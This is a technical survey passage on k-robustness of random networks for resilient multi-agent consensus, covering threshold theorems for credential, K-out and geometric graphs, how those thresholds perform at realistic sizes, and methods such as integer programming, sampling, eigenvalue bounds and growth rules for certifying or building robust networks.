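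*On Connectivity and Robustness in Random Intersection Graphs* (Zhao, Yağan and Gligor, 2019) gives the k-robustness threshold for several versions of the model. In the uniform version, every agent holds exactly h objects. Each object is in another agent's set with probability h/P, so two agents are linked with probability about h²/P when that number is small. In the binomial version, an agent holds each object independently with probability b, and the link probability is about b²P. In both versions, the threshold is where the link probability equals (ln n + (k−1) ln ln n)/n, as in an Erdős–Rényi graph.

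The theorems also assume that the number of objects is large enough. The uniform version requires h to be at least of order (ln n)³, and the binomial version requires a pool of at least order n(ln n)⁵. The theorems do not specify the constants in these bounds. If the constant in the binomial version were 1, a network of 10,000 agents would need a pool of more than 600 million objects.

The proof shows why a large pool helps. Zhao and colleagues show that one can generate a binomial intersection graph and an Erdős–Rényi graph with almost the same link probability together, so that the intersection graph almost certainly contains every link of the Erdős–Rényi graph. Because adding links never lowers a network's robustness, the intersection graph is then k-robust whenever the Erdős–Rényi graph is. A similar step extends the result from the binomial version to the uniform one.

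These conditions describe credentials that very few agents share, which is unusual. In the uniform version, the average object has nh/P holders, and the average agent has about nh²/P neighbours, which is about ln n near the threshold. If h is of order (ln n)³, the average object therefore has only about 1/(ln n)² holders. Most objects then have no holder, and an object that creates a link usually belongs to exactly two agents, so the links are almost independent of one another. A real issuer, however, may give the same credential to thousands of agents, who can then all talk to each other.

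In the general version, the number of objects per agent can follow other distributions, but the theorem requires its variance to be small compared with the squared mean divided by n(ln n)². With 10,000 agents, the standard deviation would have to be well below about 0.1% of the mean. A network in which some agents hold three credentials and others hold thirty varies far too much for the theorem to apply.

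Zhao and colleagues show that the formula can fail for k-connectivity if the pool is much smaller than the number of agents. Suppose a million agents draw on a pool of 1,000 credentials, and each agent holds each credential with probability 0.00025. Each credential then has about 250 holders, and agents have about 60 neighbours on average, well above the average of about 19 that the formula requires for k = 3. But agents hold only 0.25 credentials on average, and about 78% hold none and so have no neighbours.

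If the pool grows only like n raised to some fixed power below 1, then in the limit the network is k-connected when the average number of objects per agent is sufficiently above ln n, and not k-connected when it is sufficiently below. This threshold is the same for every k, because an agent that holds even one object shares it with a very large number of others. When the average is sufficiently below ln n, the network is not k-robust either, since every k-robust network is k-connected. Zhao and colleagues leave pools between this size and n(ln n)⁵ to future work.

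**Requiring several shared credentials.** A cautious designer might allow a link only between agents that share at least q objects. *Transitional Behavior of q-Composite Random Key Graphs with Applications to Networked Control* (Zhao, 2017) proves a k-robustness threshold for this case. The link probability is now about (h²/P)^q/q!, and the threshold is again the point where it equals (ln n + (k−1) ln ln n)/n. As q increases, agents must hold more objects to keep the same number of links. For example, at a link probability of 0.002, raising q from 1 to 2 with the same pool requires each agent to hold five to six times as many objects.

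The pool must also be larger, growing faster than n^1.5 (ln n)^2.5 for q = 2, but the network can be less sensitive to lost keys. Zhao found that with q = 1, adding one key per sensor can raise the probability of a property such as k-connectivity from near 0 to near 1. This does not happen with q of 2 or more, so Zhao recommends those values for networks that must stay k-connected after keys are revoked.

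**Close to the threshold.** The k-robustness theorems cover only offsets that grow or fall without limit. For k-connectivity in intersection graphs, Zhao and colleagues also give the limiting probability at a fixed offset α:

exp(−e^(−α)/(k−1)!).

With k = 3, the limiting probability of k-robustness is at most about 61% at α = 0 and 97.5% at α = 3. Zhao and colleagues leave its exact value to future work.

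Papers on these results use different definitions of k-robustness. An earlier conference paper, *On the Strengths of Connectivity and Robustness in General Random Intersection Graphs* (Zhao, Yağan and Gligor, 2014), compares each group of agents only with everyone outside it. The 2019 paper uses the full definition, which compares each group with every group that shares no members with it. The 2014 condition is weaker. For example, suppose two fully linked groups of three have no links between them, and a seventh agent has a link to all six. This network passes the weaker test for k = 2, although removing the seventh agent splits it in two.

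### Fewer links per agent

In an Erdős–Rényi graph, the average agent needs many more than k neighbours for the least-connected agent to have at least k. With 10,000 agents and k = 3, the threshold is an average of about 14 neighbours. A network can avoid much of this excess if every agent is guaranteed a minimum number of links.

In a random K-out graph, each agent picks K others at random, and two agents are linked if either picked the other. Every agent has at least K neighbours, and the average is about 2K. Agents can build such a network without a central coordinator, which is attractive when they have little trust in one another.

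Sood, Elumar and Yağan (2025), in *On Balancing Sparsity with Reliable Connectivity in Distributed Network Design*, proved that for k of 2 or more, a large K-out graph is almost certainly k-robust if K is at least 2k. At K = 2k, the average agent has about 4k neighbours, however large the network. Earlier proofs needed K to be of order k log k. They used (en/m)ᵐ to estimate the number of groups of m agents in a network of n, which is too high for large groups. At m = n/2, it gives about 2.33ⁿ groups, but there are fewer than 2ⁿ. Sood and colleagues replaced it with a tighter bound that uses the Beta function.

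If K is less than k, the network is almost certainly not k-connected, and therefore not k-robust. Sood and colleagues say it is an open question whether the network is k-robust when K is from k to 2k−1. A K-out graph may therefore need only half as many links as their theorem requires.

Random regular graphs, in which every agent has exactly d neighbours, offer a similar saving. Pirani and colleagues report that a large one is almost certainly k-robust, where k is at least (d − 2√(d−1))/2 rounded down. This follows from a known bound on the graph's algebraic connectivity, a number computed from its links. When this number is high, many links connect every group of up to half the agents to the rest, so the counting argument used for separate organisations also applies here. Unlike a K-out graph, a regular graph takes some coordination to build, since all agents must have the same number of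 neighbours.

The table gives the number of neighbours per agent at which each theorem guarantees (2F+1)-robustness in the limit of large n:

| F | Robustness needed | K-out graph (average) | Random regular graph (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 12 | 13 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 19 |
| 10 | 21 | 84 | 57 |

Sood and colleagues conclude that K-out graphs need far fewer links than Erdős–Rényi graphs. This is true in the limit of large n, because ln n grows without bound while 4k stays fixed, but the network may have to be very large before K-out graphs need fewer links. If we take the formulas at face value, this happens at about 2,600 agents for F = 1 and about 4 billion for F = 10.

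### Agents that connect to those nearby

Robots and vehicles can often communicate only with others within some range. In a geometric graph, each agent has a position, and two agents are linked if they are within a fixed distance ρ of each other.

Zhang and colleagues proved that if agents on a line are spread over more than 3ρ, their network is k-robust exactly when it is k-connected. Over a shorter span, a k-connected network is still at least ⌊k/2⌋-robust. Both results hold for any positions, random or not.

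This is because every stretch of length ρ between the two end agents of a k-connected line contains at least k agents. If a stretch had fewer, removing them would cut the line in two. If a group has no members in one of these stretches, its member nearest to that stretch has at least k non-members within range, so the group is k-reachable. The remaining case is two groups that both have members in every such stretch. If the line is long enough, a member of one of them then has k neighbours outside its own group.

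Zhang and colleagues give a sufficient density for agents placed at random on a line of length l, with a fixed range ρ. For large l, the network is almost certainly k-robust if the average number of agents in a stretch of length ρ exceeds (k+1) ln l by some fixed factor. Under this condition, raising k by one requires about ln l more agents per stretch, compared with only ln ln n more neighbours per agent in an Erdős–Rényi graph.

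In two dimensions, connectivity no longer guarantees robustness, because the two-team network can be laid out on a plane. Each team forms a row shorter than ρ, so all teammates are within range of each other. The two rows lie side by side with a gap just under ρ, so each agent can reach the counterpart directly opposite but no one else in that row.

This layout shows that a designer can't infer k-robustness from k-connectivity for agents on a plane. It requires careful placement, so it isn't evidence that agents scattered at random would form a fragile network. But a robot team moving in two parallel columns could drift into a similar pattern.

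### What these theorems assume

Apart from the result of Shahrivar and colleagues on growing robustness, all the theorems for random networks keep k constant while n grows without limit. They give no error bound for a network of 100 or 10,000 agents, and they don't cover an F that grows with the network. For example, a designer who wants to tolerate any 1% of agents being compromised needs F = 1 for 100 agents and F = 100 for 10,000. The F-local assumption is less restrictive here because it doesn't limit the total number of compromised agents.

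The theorems also depend on how links form. Pirani and colleagues say that networks in which a few agents have very many links need more study. But Zhang and colleagues showed that k-connectivity and k-robustness coincide in preferential attachment, one common model of how such networks grow.

Finally, links must form independently of who is compromised. (2F+1)-robustness protects against every set of compromised agents that the F-total or F-local assumption allows, even if the attacker examines the finished network and chooses the best targets. But if compromised agents refuse links they would have had under the random graph model, the network may be less robust than the theorem predicts.

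Extra links never lower k-robustness, but they can break the F-local assumption. In a K-out graph, for example, 20 compromised agents scattered across a large network could all pick the same honest agent, which would then have at least 20 compromised neighbours. In a credential network, an attacker who steals one widely held credential gains a link to every agent that holds it.

An Erdős–Rényi network is easier to protect if at most F agents are compromised in total and they are chosen before any links form. The links between honest agents are then still random, so the honest agents form an Erdős–Rényi graph. The exact condition for Byzantine agents that LeBlanc and colleagues proved requires only that this graph be (F+1)-robust. Its threshold is about (ln n + F ln ln n)/n, with F in place of 2F. For 10,000 agents and F = 2, the average number of neighbours at the threshold is about 14, compared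 with about 18 when the attacker sees the network before choosing whom to compromise. The lower threshold holds even if the compromised agents choose their own links, because no honest agent can have more than F compromised neighbours.

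## How the thresholds perform at real network sizes

The threshold theorems describe networks that grow without limit, but a designer needs to know how likely a network of a particular size is to be k-robust. For Erdős–Rényi graphs, the designer can largely estimate this by counting neighbours. Every agent in a k-robust network has at least k neighbours, so the probability that all agents have at least k neighbours is an upper bound on the probability of k-robustness. This bound is easy to calculate for any n and p.

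### Networks set exactly at the threshold

When np exceeds its threshold value by an offset of α, a large network has on average about e^(−α)/(k−1)! agents with fewer than k neighbours. Such agents are rare and almost independent of one another, so their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution. The chance that there are none tends to the limit already given for credential networks:

exp(−e^(−α)/(k−1)!).

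Zhao uses the same limit for the k-connectivity of Erdős–Rényi graphs. With α = 0 and k = 3, the limit is about 61%, so a designer who wants F = 1 and sets p exactly at the threshold will get a network that isn't 3-robust at least 39% of the time, however large the network is. Near-certainty needs a positive offset from the threshold. *k-connectivity of Random Graphs and Random Geometric Graphs in Node Fault Model* (2018) found that when nodes can fail and p is exactly at the threshold for that model, the chance of losing k-connectivity also tends to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

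Real networks do worse than the limit. With 10,000 agents and k = 3, the threshold gives about 13.7 neighbours per agent. On average 1.26 agents then have fewer than three neighbours, and the chance that none do is about 28%. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes, with np as the approximate number of neighbours per agent:

| Agents | np at the threshold for k = 3 | Chance that every agent has at least 3 neighbours | np needed for a 99.9% chance |
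|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.7 | 20% | 15.5 |
| 10,000 | 13.7 | 28% | 21.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.1 | 35% | 26.7 |

Even a billion agents would reach only 41%. Convergence is slow because the limit is calculated by replacing np with ln n in the number of ways an agent can have exactly two neighbours. At the threshold, np is larger than ln n by a factor of 1 + 2 ln ln n/ln n, which is 1.48 for 10,000 agents. The expected number of agents with exactly two neighbours grows with the square of this factor, so it is about 1.1, compared with 0.5 in the limit. Agents with one neighbour or none add another 0.17. The factor tends to 1 as n grows, but ln ln n/ln n shrinks too slowly for the factor to get close to 1 in any realistic network.

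The gap is also large for F = 2, which requires k = 5. With 10,000 agents at the threshold, the chance that every agent has at least five neighbours is about 46%, compared with 96% in the limit as the number of agents grows.

### How much neighbour counts miss

A network can fail to be 3-robust even if every agent has at least three neighbours. This is most likely to happen when two linked agents have only two other neighbours each. Then neither agent has three neighbours outside the pair, and no other agent can have more than two neighbours inside it.

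With 10,000 agents at the threshold, the average number of such pairs is about 0.001, and larger groups that fail in a similar way are even rarer. The 28% upper limit is therefore almost exactly the actual chance of 3-robustness. With 100 agents, the average number of such pairs is about 0.07, which lowers the chance from 20% to about 19%. These pairs hardly matter at the higher densities in the last column of the table.

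For networks of this size, the theorem is right about what causes failure, and the remedy is practical. With 10,000 agents, raising the figure from 28% to 99.9% takes about 60% more links, and the network still has only about 0.2% of all possible links.

### Design rules based on the limit

Zhao used the limit to derive a rule for choosing the offset, which should be at least −ln[(k−1)! ln(1/t)] to reach a target probability t. For k = 3 and t = 99.9%, this is about 6.2. In an Erdős–Rényi graph with 10,000 agents, the rule calls for an average of 19.9 neighbours per agent. The probability that every agent has at least three is then 99.5%, so the failure rate is about 0.5%, five times the intended 0.1%.

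Zhao derived the rule for k-connectivity and recommends the same parameters for k-robustness, although the k-robustness theorem does not cover fixed offsets.

The error can be much larger in networks of shared credentials. In one of Zhao's examples, 1,000 sensors each hold 88 keys from a pool of 50,000, and two sensors can communicate if they share at least two keys. Zhao gives the chance of 3-connectivity as 95%. But two sensors share at least two keys with probability 0.0106, so each sensor has about 10.6 neighbours on average. The chance that every sensor has at least three neighbours is only about 20%. Both 3-connectivity and 3-robustness require this, so neither can be more likely.

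Part of the discrepancy is already present in Zhao's limit formula, which gives 86% for these values rather than 95%. The formula also uses an approximate link probability, 0.0120 here, which overstates the number of neighbours by about 13%. The rest of the discrepancy comes from slow convergence, as in Erdős–Rényi graphs. A small change is again enough to fix the problem. With 96 keys per sensor, the chance that every sensor has at least three neighbours is about 96%. A designer can avoid this mistake without running simulations by calculating the exact link probability and the chance that some sensor has too few neighbours.

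### Seven agents

Lee and colleagues used the threshold formula for far smaller networks of seven agents. They tested several kinds of network, including Erdős–Rényi graphs. They set F = 3 and required the network to be 4-robust, because their method is based on (F+1)-robustness. For n = 7 and k = 4, the formula gives p = 0.563. If p follows the formula as n grows, the chance that every agent has at least four neighbours approaches 85%.

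For seven agents, the formula can't work well because it gives each agent only 3.4 neighbours on average, and every agent needs at least four. Raising k by one adds ln ln n neighbours per agent, which is less than one for 15 agents or fewer, so in networks this small the shortfall grows as k rises.

The exact chance of 4-robustness is simple to work out for seven agents, because the network is 4-robust exactly when every group of up to three agents is 4-reachable. A group of four or more has at most three agents outside it, so it can't be 4-reachable. If the network is split into a group of up to three and everyone else, 4-robustness therefore requires the smaller group to be 4-reachable.

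Groups of three are the most demanding. Only four agents are outside the group, so at least one member must have links to all four. This leaves room for very few missing links. There are 21 possible links, and the network is 4-robust only in these cases:

- no link is missing (1 network);
- any one link is missing (21 networks);
- any two links are missing (210 networks);
- three links are missing, and the missing links form a triangle or a path (455 networks).

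Other sets of three missing links break the condition. For example, suppose the missing links would have joined six different agents in three pairs. In a group made up of one agent from each pair, each of the three members lacks a link to its partner outside the group. Every network with four or more missing links also fails.

Only 687 of about 2.1 million possible networks are therefore 4-robust. At p = 0.563, the chance of drawing one of them is about 0.21%. Neighbour counts are a poor guide to robustness at this size, because the chance that every agent has at least four neighbours is 2.8%, more than ten times the chance of 4-robustness. To draw a 4-robust network 99.9% of the time, a designer would need p of about 0.989, which would link almost every pair of agents.

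Lee and colleagues tested each random graph for robustness before using it, so they did not have to rely on the formula alone to know that the network was 4-robust. At these settings, a designer can expect to draw about 480 graphs to find one that passes.

The test also restricts the experiment to nearly complete networks. Any graph that passes has at least 18 of the 21 possible links, while a typical Erdős–Rényi graph at p = 0.563 has about 12. Results on these graphs are therefore weak evidence of how agents would fare on sparse random networks.

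A second experiment used nine agents and also required 4-robustness. The formula gives p = 0.507, or an average of 4.05 neighbours per agent. Nine agents need at least 18 links for each to have four neighbours, and about 40% of random draws have fewer.

### Simulations of credential networks

Simulation could in principle show how k-robustness behaves in networks where exact counting is impractical. In 2014, Zhao and colleagues simulated networks of 2,000 agents with a pool of 20,000 objects, generating 1,000 networks for each setting. They plotted the share that were k-connected and the share that were k-robust, for k = 2 and 6 in the binomial version and k = 3 and 4 in the uniform version. Both shares rose sharply over a narrow range, and for each k the two curves were close together. An extended version of their paper has similar plots, with lines marking the predicted thresholds.

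The simulations are good evidence about k-connectivity, which a computer can check quickly, but weak evidence about k-robustness, because neither paper explains how the researchers tested for it. They can't have checked every pair of separate groups, since 2,000 agents form about 10^954 such pairs. They may have used a cleverer method or inferred robustness from something simpler. If they used neighbour counts, for example, the curves would be close whether or not the networks were robust.

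A documented test would have been especially useful because the simulations' settings are far from those in the k-robustness theorems. For 2,000 agents, the theorem for the binomial version would require about 50 million objects if its unspecified constant were 1, but the simulations used 20,000. If the robustness curves are right, the formula holds far outside the range in which anyone has proved it.

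In the same settings, it can be hard to place a real network at a chosen offset, because agents can only hold whole objects. In the uniform version with k = 3, the formula puts the threshold at 10.8 objects per agent. The chance that every agent has at least three neighbours is below 1% with 10 objects each, about 38% with 11, 88% with 12 and 98.5% with 13. A designer who rounds 10.8 up to 11 will therefore usually get a network in which some agent has fewer than three neighbours, though two more objects per agent largely prevent this.

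Zhao also ran simulations for agents that must share at least two or three keys, with 500 networks for each setting. The plots of these results also include k-robustness, and Zhao again does not describe the test for it.

### Finite-size results for K-out graphs

Every agent in a K-out graph has at least K neighbours, which removes the main cause of failure in Erdős–Rényi graphs. Sood and colleagues proved bounds for networks of a given size, but these cover only connectivity, or 1-robustness, which guarantees agreement only when no agents are compromised (F = 0).

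The chance that a K-out graph is disconnected shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(K²−1). The exponent comes from the smallest group that can be cut off, K+1 agents who all pick one another. There are on the order of n^(K+1) such possible groups. Each member picks only the other K members with probability of order 1/n^K, so all K+1 members do so with probability of order 1/n^(K(K+1)). Multiplying the number of groups by this probability gives 1/n^(K²−1).

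Sood and colleagues' bound shows that when 16 agents each pick two others, the chance of a disconnected network is at most 1 in 1,183. Earlier bounds gave 1 in 102 and 1 in 26. With 35 agents, the new bound is 1 in 17,834. They generated a million networks for each plotted size and compared the observed share of connected networks with their bounds.

Even the new bound is very conservative. Adding up the chances that each possible group of the 16 agents is cut off gives about a two-in-a-million chance that the network is disconnected. An Erdős–Rényi graph with the same average number of neighbours, about 3.7, would leave at least one agent with no links about 20% of the time.

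For higher levels of robustness, Sood and colleagues' theorem that K = 2k is enough applies only in the limit of large n. There is reason to expect it to hold at smaller n than the Erdős–Rényi formula does, because small groups can't fail to be k-reachable. With k = 3 and K = 6, for example, each member of a group of four can pick at most three agents inside the group, so it must pick at least three outside. Only groups of five or more can fail, and only if many independent choices fall inside the same group.

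Sood and colleagues checked the theorem on networks of 20 agents, which are small enough to test for robustness directly. For each K from 1 to 12, they generated 500 networks and recorded the lowest and highest robustness. Every network's robustness was at least K/2 rounded down, the value the theorem predicts for large n, and no network was more than K-robust.

The lowest robustness was always below K, which suggests that K = k may not be enough for k-robustness. Sood and colleagues caution that the small size of the network could explain this. It must explain the results for K = 11 and 12, because no network of 20 agents is more than 10-robust.

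The simulations also can't show that failures are as rare as 0.1%. If 500 networks all pass, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 networks without a failure for each combination of n and K that a designer might use.

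## Checking or constructing a particular network

A failure rate describes the random model that produced a network. A designer who has the full map of one network can instead test it directly, however its links formed. The test is easy for k = 1, because 1-robustness is ordinary connectivity. But Zhang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network is k-robust is coNP-complete for every k of 2 or more.

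### Why testing is hard

A yes-or-no problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For k-robustness, the evidence is a pair of groups, neither of which is k-reachable. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. A quick method for checking k-robustness on all networks would therefore show that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

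A "yes" probably has no such evidence in general. If every k-robust network had a short proof of its robustness, NP would equal coNP, which researchers also doubt. The obvious proof checks every pair of groups, and the number of pairs roughly triples with each added agent. There are 966 pairs for seven agents, about 1.7 billion for 20, and about 10^47 for 100. Some k-robust networks do have short proofs, though, and a designer can look for one or build a network that has one.

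Zhang and colleagues proved the result by turning NAE3SAT, a puzzle known to be hard, into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each containing three items, and each item is a true-or-false variable or its opposite. A solution sets the variables so that every clause has at least one true item and at least one false one. The network has two large blocks, called True and False, and all agents within a block are linked to each other. Each variable adds one agent for itself and one for its opposite, and each clause adds nine agents, three of which stand for its items.

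Suppose we divide this network in two so that no agent has more than one neighbour on the other side. Each block must stay on one side, because splitting it would give some member at least two neighbours on the other side. The other links force the two blocks onto opposite sides, separate each variable from its opposite, and keep the three items of a clause from all being on the same side. Every such division therefore gives a solution to the puzzle, and every solution gives such a division, so determining whether a network can be divided this way is as hard as solving the puzzle.

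k-robustness also allows agents to belong to neither group, so a bad pair might exist even when the puzzle has no solution. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues made three copies of the network and merged the three True blocks into one and the three False blocks into another. At most one agent from each merged block can be left out of the groups, so at least one copy keeps both its blocks whole and must still divide cleanly. A further change extends the proof from k = 2 to every larger k.

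Robustness is hard even to approximate. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a pair of groups that gives a network's robustness to within a factor of less than two. Such an algorithm could distinguish networks with robustness 1 from those with robustness 2, which is already hard.

### Exact tests for small networks

These results describe the worst case as networks grow, so they don't rule out exact tests on small networks. *Determining r- and (r,s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Usevitch and Panagou, 2019) turns the search into a standard optimisation problem that commercial software can solve.

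*Determining r-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (2018) uses the network's Laplacian matrix L, an n-by-n table for n agents. Its diagonal holds each agent's number of neighbours, and the other entries are −1 for linked pairs and 0 for unlinked pairs. A list b of zeros and ones marks the members of a group. For any member i, the i-th entry of Lb is its total number of neighbours minus those inside the group, which is the number outside. For non-members, the entry is zero or negative. The paper shows that the network's robustness is therefore the smallest t for which there are two non-empty groups, b¹ and b², with no member in common and no entry of Lb¹ or Lb² above t.

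The software first lets the entries of b¹ and b² be fractions, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on t. It then fixes entries at 0 or 1, case by case, which raises the bound. A designer who needs F = 1 can stop once the bound exceeds 2, because robustness is a whole number and must then be at least 3. Earlier exact algorithms could only lower an upper bound as they ran, so stopping one early gave no guarantee.

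Usevitch and Panagou tested 16,800 random networks of 7 to 25 agents, including Erdős–Rényi graphs. Every calculation of k finished within their limit of 1,000 seconds on a desktop computer. When they also calculated s, the second number in (r,s)-robustness, 62 runs reached the limit, all on networks with at least 21 agents and a link probability of 0.8. For seven or eight agents, checking every pair was faster on average than their method, though both generally took less than a tenth of a second.

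Larger networks soon become impractical to check. If agents can be split into fractions, the software can put half of every agent in each group, which gives t = 0 on any network. It therefore finds useful bounds only after considering many cases. Usevitch and Panagou cite an estimate that better algorithms and hardware made solvers of this type 800 billion times faster over 25 years. The same speedup would let a search through every pair of groups handle only about 25 more agents.

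### Sampling and learned tests

*A Sample-Based Algorithm for Approximately Testing r-Robustness of a Digraph* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives up some precision to test larger networks. The algorithm picks a random sample of agents and tries every way of dividing it into two groups and a remainder. For each division, it assigns the other agents according to how many neighbours they have in each part, corrects the assignments once, and checks whether the result is a bad pair.

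The algorithm always accepts networks that are (k+εn)-robust, where the designer chooses ε, and with a chosen probability rejects those that are not k-robust. It may accept or reject networks in between. If each run wrongly accepts a network that is not k-robust at most one time in three, seven independent runs reduce the chance of missing it to less than 1 in 1,000. A rejection comes with a pair of groups that anyone can check, but an acceptance comes with no proof, so a sceptic would have to run the test again.

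Every agent must also have more than 2k + εn neighbours. Any group smaller than εn is then k-reachable, so the algorithm only has to find large groups, which a random sample can detect. Yi and colleagues argue that designers need to give each agent many neighbours anyway, because an attacker can quickly find the agent with the fewest.

This condition rules out sparse networks. With 10,000 agents, k = 3 and ε = 0.01, every agent would need more than 106 neighbours. A smaller ε relaxes the condition, but the bound on the running time grows exponentially in roughly 1/ε². For a fixed ε, the running time grows in proportion to the number of links, so the test suits large, dense networks.

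Other researchers have used heuristic search and machine learning. Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, note that the faster methods either lack guarantees or assume something about the network's structure. Finding a bad pair by heuristic search proves that the network lacks the required robustness, but failing to find one does not certify the network.

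### A bound from one eigenvalue

For networks with two-way links, a single number gives a guaranteed minimum robustness. An eigenvalue of the Laplacian is a number λ for which some list of values x, not all zero, satisfies Lx = λx. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second-smallest, λ₂, is the algebraic connectivity, and every network is at least ⌈λ₂/2⌉-robust. Usevitch and Panagou list algebraic connectivity among the earlier ways to bound robustness from below. The proof works by averaging:

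1. Give each agent a number xᵢ so that the numbers add up to 0. By a standard property of λ₂, the sum of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² over all links is at least λ₂ times the sum of the xᵢ².
2. Take a group of m agents. Give each member the number 1 − m/n and everyone else −m/n. Each link that leaves the group adds 1 to the first sum, and all other links add 0. The squares of the agents' numbers add up to m(n−m)/n. At least λ₂m(n−m)/n links therefore leave the group.
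3. If the group has at most half the agents, (n−m)/n is at least 1/2. Its members then have at least λ₂/2 outside neighbours on average, so some member has at least that many. This number is whole, so it is at least ⌈λ₂/2⌉.
4. As in the threshold proof, checking groups of up to half the agents is enough, so the network is ⌈λ₂/2⌉-robust.

In a complete network, λ₂ = n, so the bound is ⌈n/2⌉, which is the exact robustness. In the two-team network, the vector with value 1 for every agent on one team and −1 for every agent on the other is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. Each agent's value differs by 2 from that of its one counterpart and by 0 from those of its teammates, so multiplying by L doubles every value. The other non-zero eigenvalues are n/2 and n/2 + 2, so λ₂ = 2 when there are at least four agents. The bound is then 1, which is again exact, even though each agent has n/2 neighbours.

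Certifying that a network is (2F+1)-robust requires λ₂ to be greater than 4F. Applying step 2 to a single agent shows that λ₂ can exceed 4F only if every agent has at least 4F neighbours, whereas a (2F+1)-robust network may have agents with only 2F+1. For F = 10, that is 40 neighbours instead of 21. The method therefore fails to certify some robust networks, but every network it certifies is robust.

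The check is also quick, because standard software can calculate λ₂ for a sparse network of many thousands of agents. A designer can draw a random network, calculate its λ₂, and draw another if λ₂ is too low. Once a network passes, the random model's failure rate no longer matters.

The earlier figures for random regular graphs used the same bound but rounded down. Rounding up, as step 3 allows, reduces the number of neighbours needed in a large network from 13 to 11 for F = 1 and from 19 to 16 for F = 2.

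### Growing a robust network

A designer can avoid the testing problem by building the network with a method proven to make it k-robust. Zhang and colleagues describe a rule from earlier work that a k-robust network stays k-robust when a new agent joins with links to at least k existing members, no matter which members those are.

The proof considers any two groups in the enlarged network. If the newcomer is in neither, the old network already guarantees that one of them is k-reachable. If the newcomer forms a group alone, it has k neighbours outside that group. Otherwise, the newcomer shares its group with existing agents. Without the newcomer, one of the two groups has a member with k neighbours outside its group in the old network. Those neighbours are existing agents, so they are still outside the group when the newcomer is included.

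For F = 1, the designer can start with five agents all linked to one another, which is the smallest complete network that is 3-robust. Each new agent then links to any three existing members. A network of 10,000 agents built this way has 29,995 links, or about six neighbours per agent. An Erdős–Rényi graph of this size needs about 108,000 links for a 99.9% chance that every agent has at least three neighbours. Any 3-robust network of this size has at least 15,000 links.

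The proof is a list of agents in the order they joined, with k links from each newcomer to earlier members. Anyone can check it in one pass. The rule also works for one-way links if each newcomer receives information from at least k members. It applies whether or not newcomers are honest, so compromised newcomers still count towards F.

This explains why k-connectivity and k-robustness coincide in preferential attachment, where newcomers favour members that already have many links. Those preferences create a few very well-connected agents, but the rule holds whichever neighbours a newcomer chooses. However, the network must start out k-robust. If it starts as two teams and each newcomer links only to members of one team, the standoff remains however large the network grows.

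The rule can sometimes certify an existing network too. The check starts with a group known to be k-robust and repeatedly adds any agent with at least k links to the group. If every agent eventually joins, the whole network is k-robust; otherwise, the check is inconclusive. Sparse random networks are poor candidates because they rarely contain a small, dense group to start from.

The growth rule can guarantee more robustness than the eigenvalue bound does. Suppose that, after the first five agents, each newcomer links to the three most recent arrivals until there are 1,000 agents. The resulting network is 3-robust. But only six links join the first 500 agents to the last 500, so λ₂ is at most 0.024 by step 2 of the eigenvalue proof, and the eigenvalue bound guarantees only 1-robustness. The low λ₂ reflects a real weakness, since information needs more than 300 rounds to travel from one end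 of the network to the other. A designer who also wants fast agreement should have newcomers choose their neighbours from a wider range of agents.

### Maximum robustness with the fewest links

Lee and Panagou asked how few links a network of n agents needs to reach the highest possible robustness, γ = ⌈n/2⌉. For odd n, the minimum is 3γ(γ−1)/2 links. Their design links γ+1 agents all to one another, then links each of the other γ−2 agents to any γ of those first γ+1.

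The proof that fewer links can't work begins by splitting the agents into groups of γ−1 and γ. Members of the larger group have at most γ−1 neighbours outside it, so some member of the smaller group must have links to all γ agents in the larger one. Repeating this step with different splits shows that the network must contain γ+1 agents all linked to one another. Each of the remaining γ−2 agents then requires at least γ further links.

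With seven agents, γ = 4 and the minimum is 18 links, which matches the earlier count of 4-robust networks. The design can produce all 455 of the 18-link networks in that count.

For even n, γ agents start with links to everyone. The designer then chooses ⌈(γ−2)/2⌉ separate pairs of these agents and removes the link within each pair. Lee and Panagou also found the fewest links for (γ,γ)-robustness, which allows the largest possible number of malicious agents under the F-total assumption. The table gives the number of links for each design, with the F it guarantees against malicious agents in brackets:

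| Agents | All possible links | Fewest for γ-robustness | Fewest for (γ,γ)-robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 21 | 18 (F = 1) | 21 (F = 3) |
| 30 | 435 | 323 (F = 7) | 428 (F = 14) |
| 105 | 5,460 | 4,134 (F = 26) | 5,460 (F = 52) |
| 300 | 44,850 | 33,601 (F = 74) | 44,775 (F = 149) |

A network can reach maximum k-robustness with about three quarters of the links of a complete network, but (γ,γ)-robustness requires almost all of them. However, (γ,γ)-robustness is easy to check. If the number of agents n is odd, the network must be complete. If n is even, at most ⌊γ/2⌋ links may be missing, and no agent may be missing more than one. With 100 agents, up to 25 links may be missing.

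These designs have no spare links. Lee and Panagou simulated nine agents on a 5-robust network with the minimum of 30 links. Two agents were Byzantine and reported 100 to some neighbours and −100 to others. The honest agents reached agreement, but they failed to do so from the same starting values after one link was removed. A designer whose channels sometimes fail would need extra links.

A designer may not need maximum robustness. For F = 1, seven agents need only 3-robustness. Starting with five agents and nine links, then adding two newcomers with three links each, gives 15 links instead of the 18 needed for maximum robustness. Lee and Panagou leave the minimum for lower levels of robustness to future work, but they prove that every k-robust network has at least 3k(k−1)/2 links. For F = 24 among 100 agents, which requires k = 49, that is at least 3,528 links. Adding three newcomers with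 49 links each to their 97-agent design gives 3,675 links, so at most 4% of them are unnecessary.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ mainly in how much of the network the designer knows or controls:

| Method | What it needs | What it establishes | Suitable networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programming | Every link | Exact robustness | Up to 25 agents in published tests |
| Sampling | Every link, and many neighbours per agent | k-robustness, with a small chance of error | Large and dense |
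| Eigenvalue bound | Every link, all two-way | A minimum, sometimes far too low | Many thousands of agents |
| Growth rule | A k-robust start and k links per newcomer | A minimum of k | Any size |
| Fewest-link design | Control of every link | Maximum robustness | Any size, if dense links are affordable |

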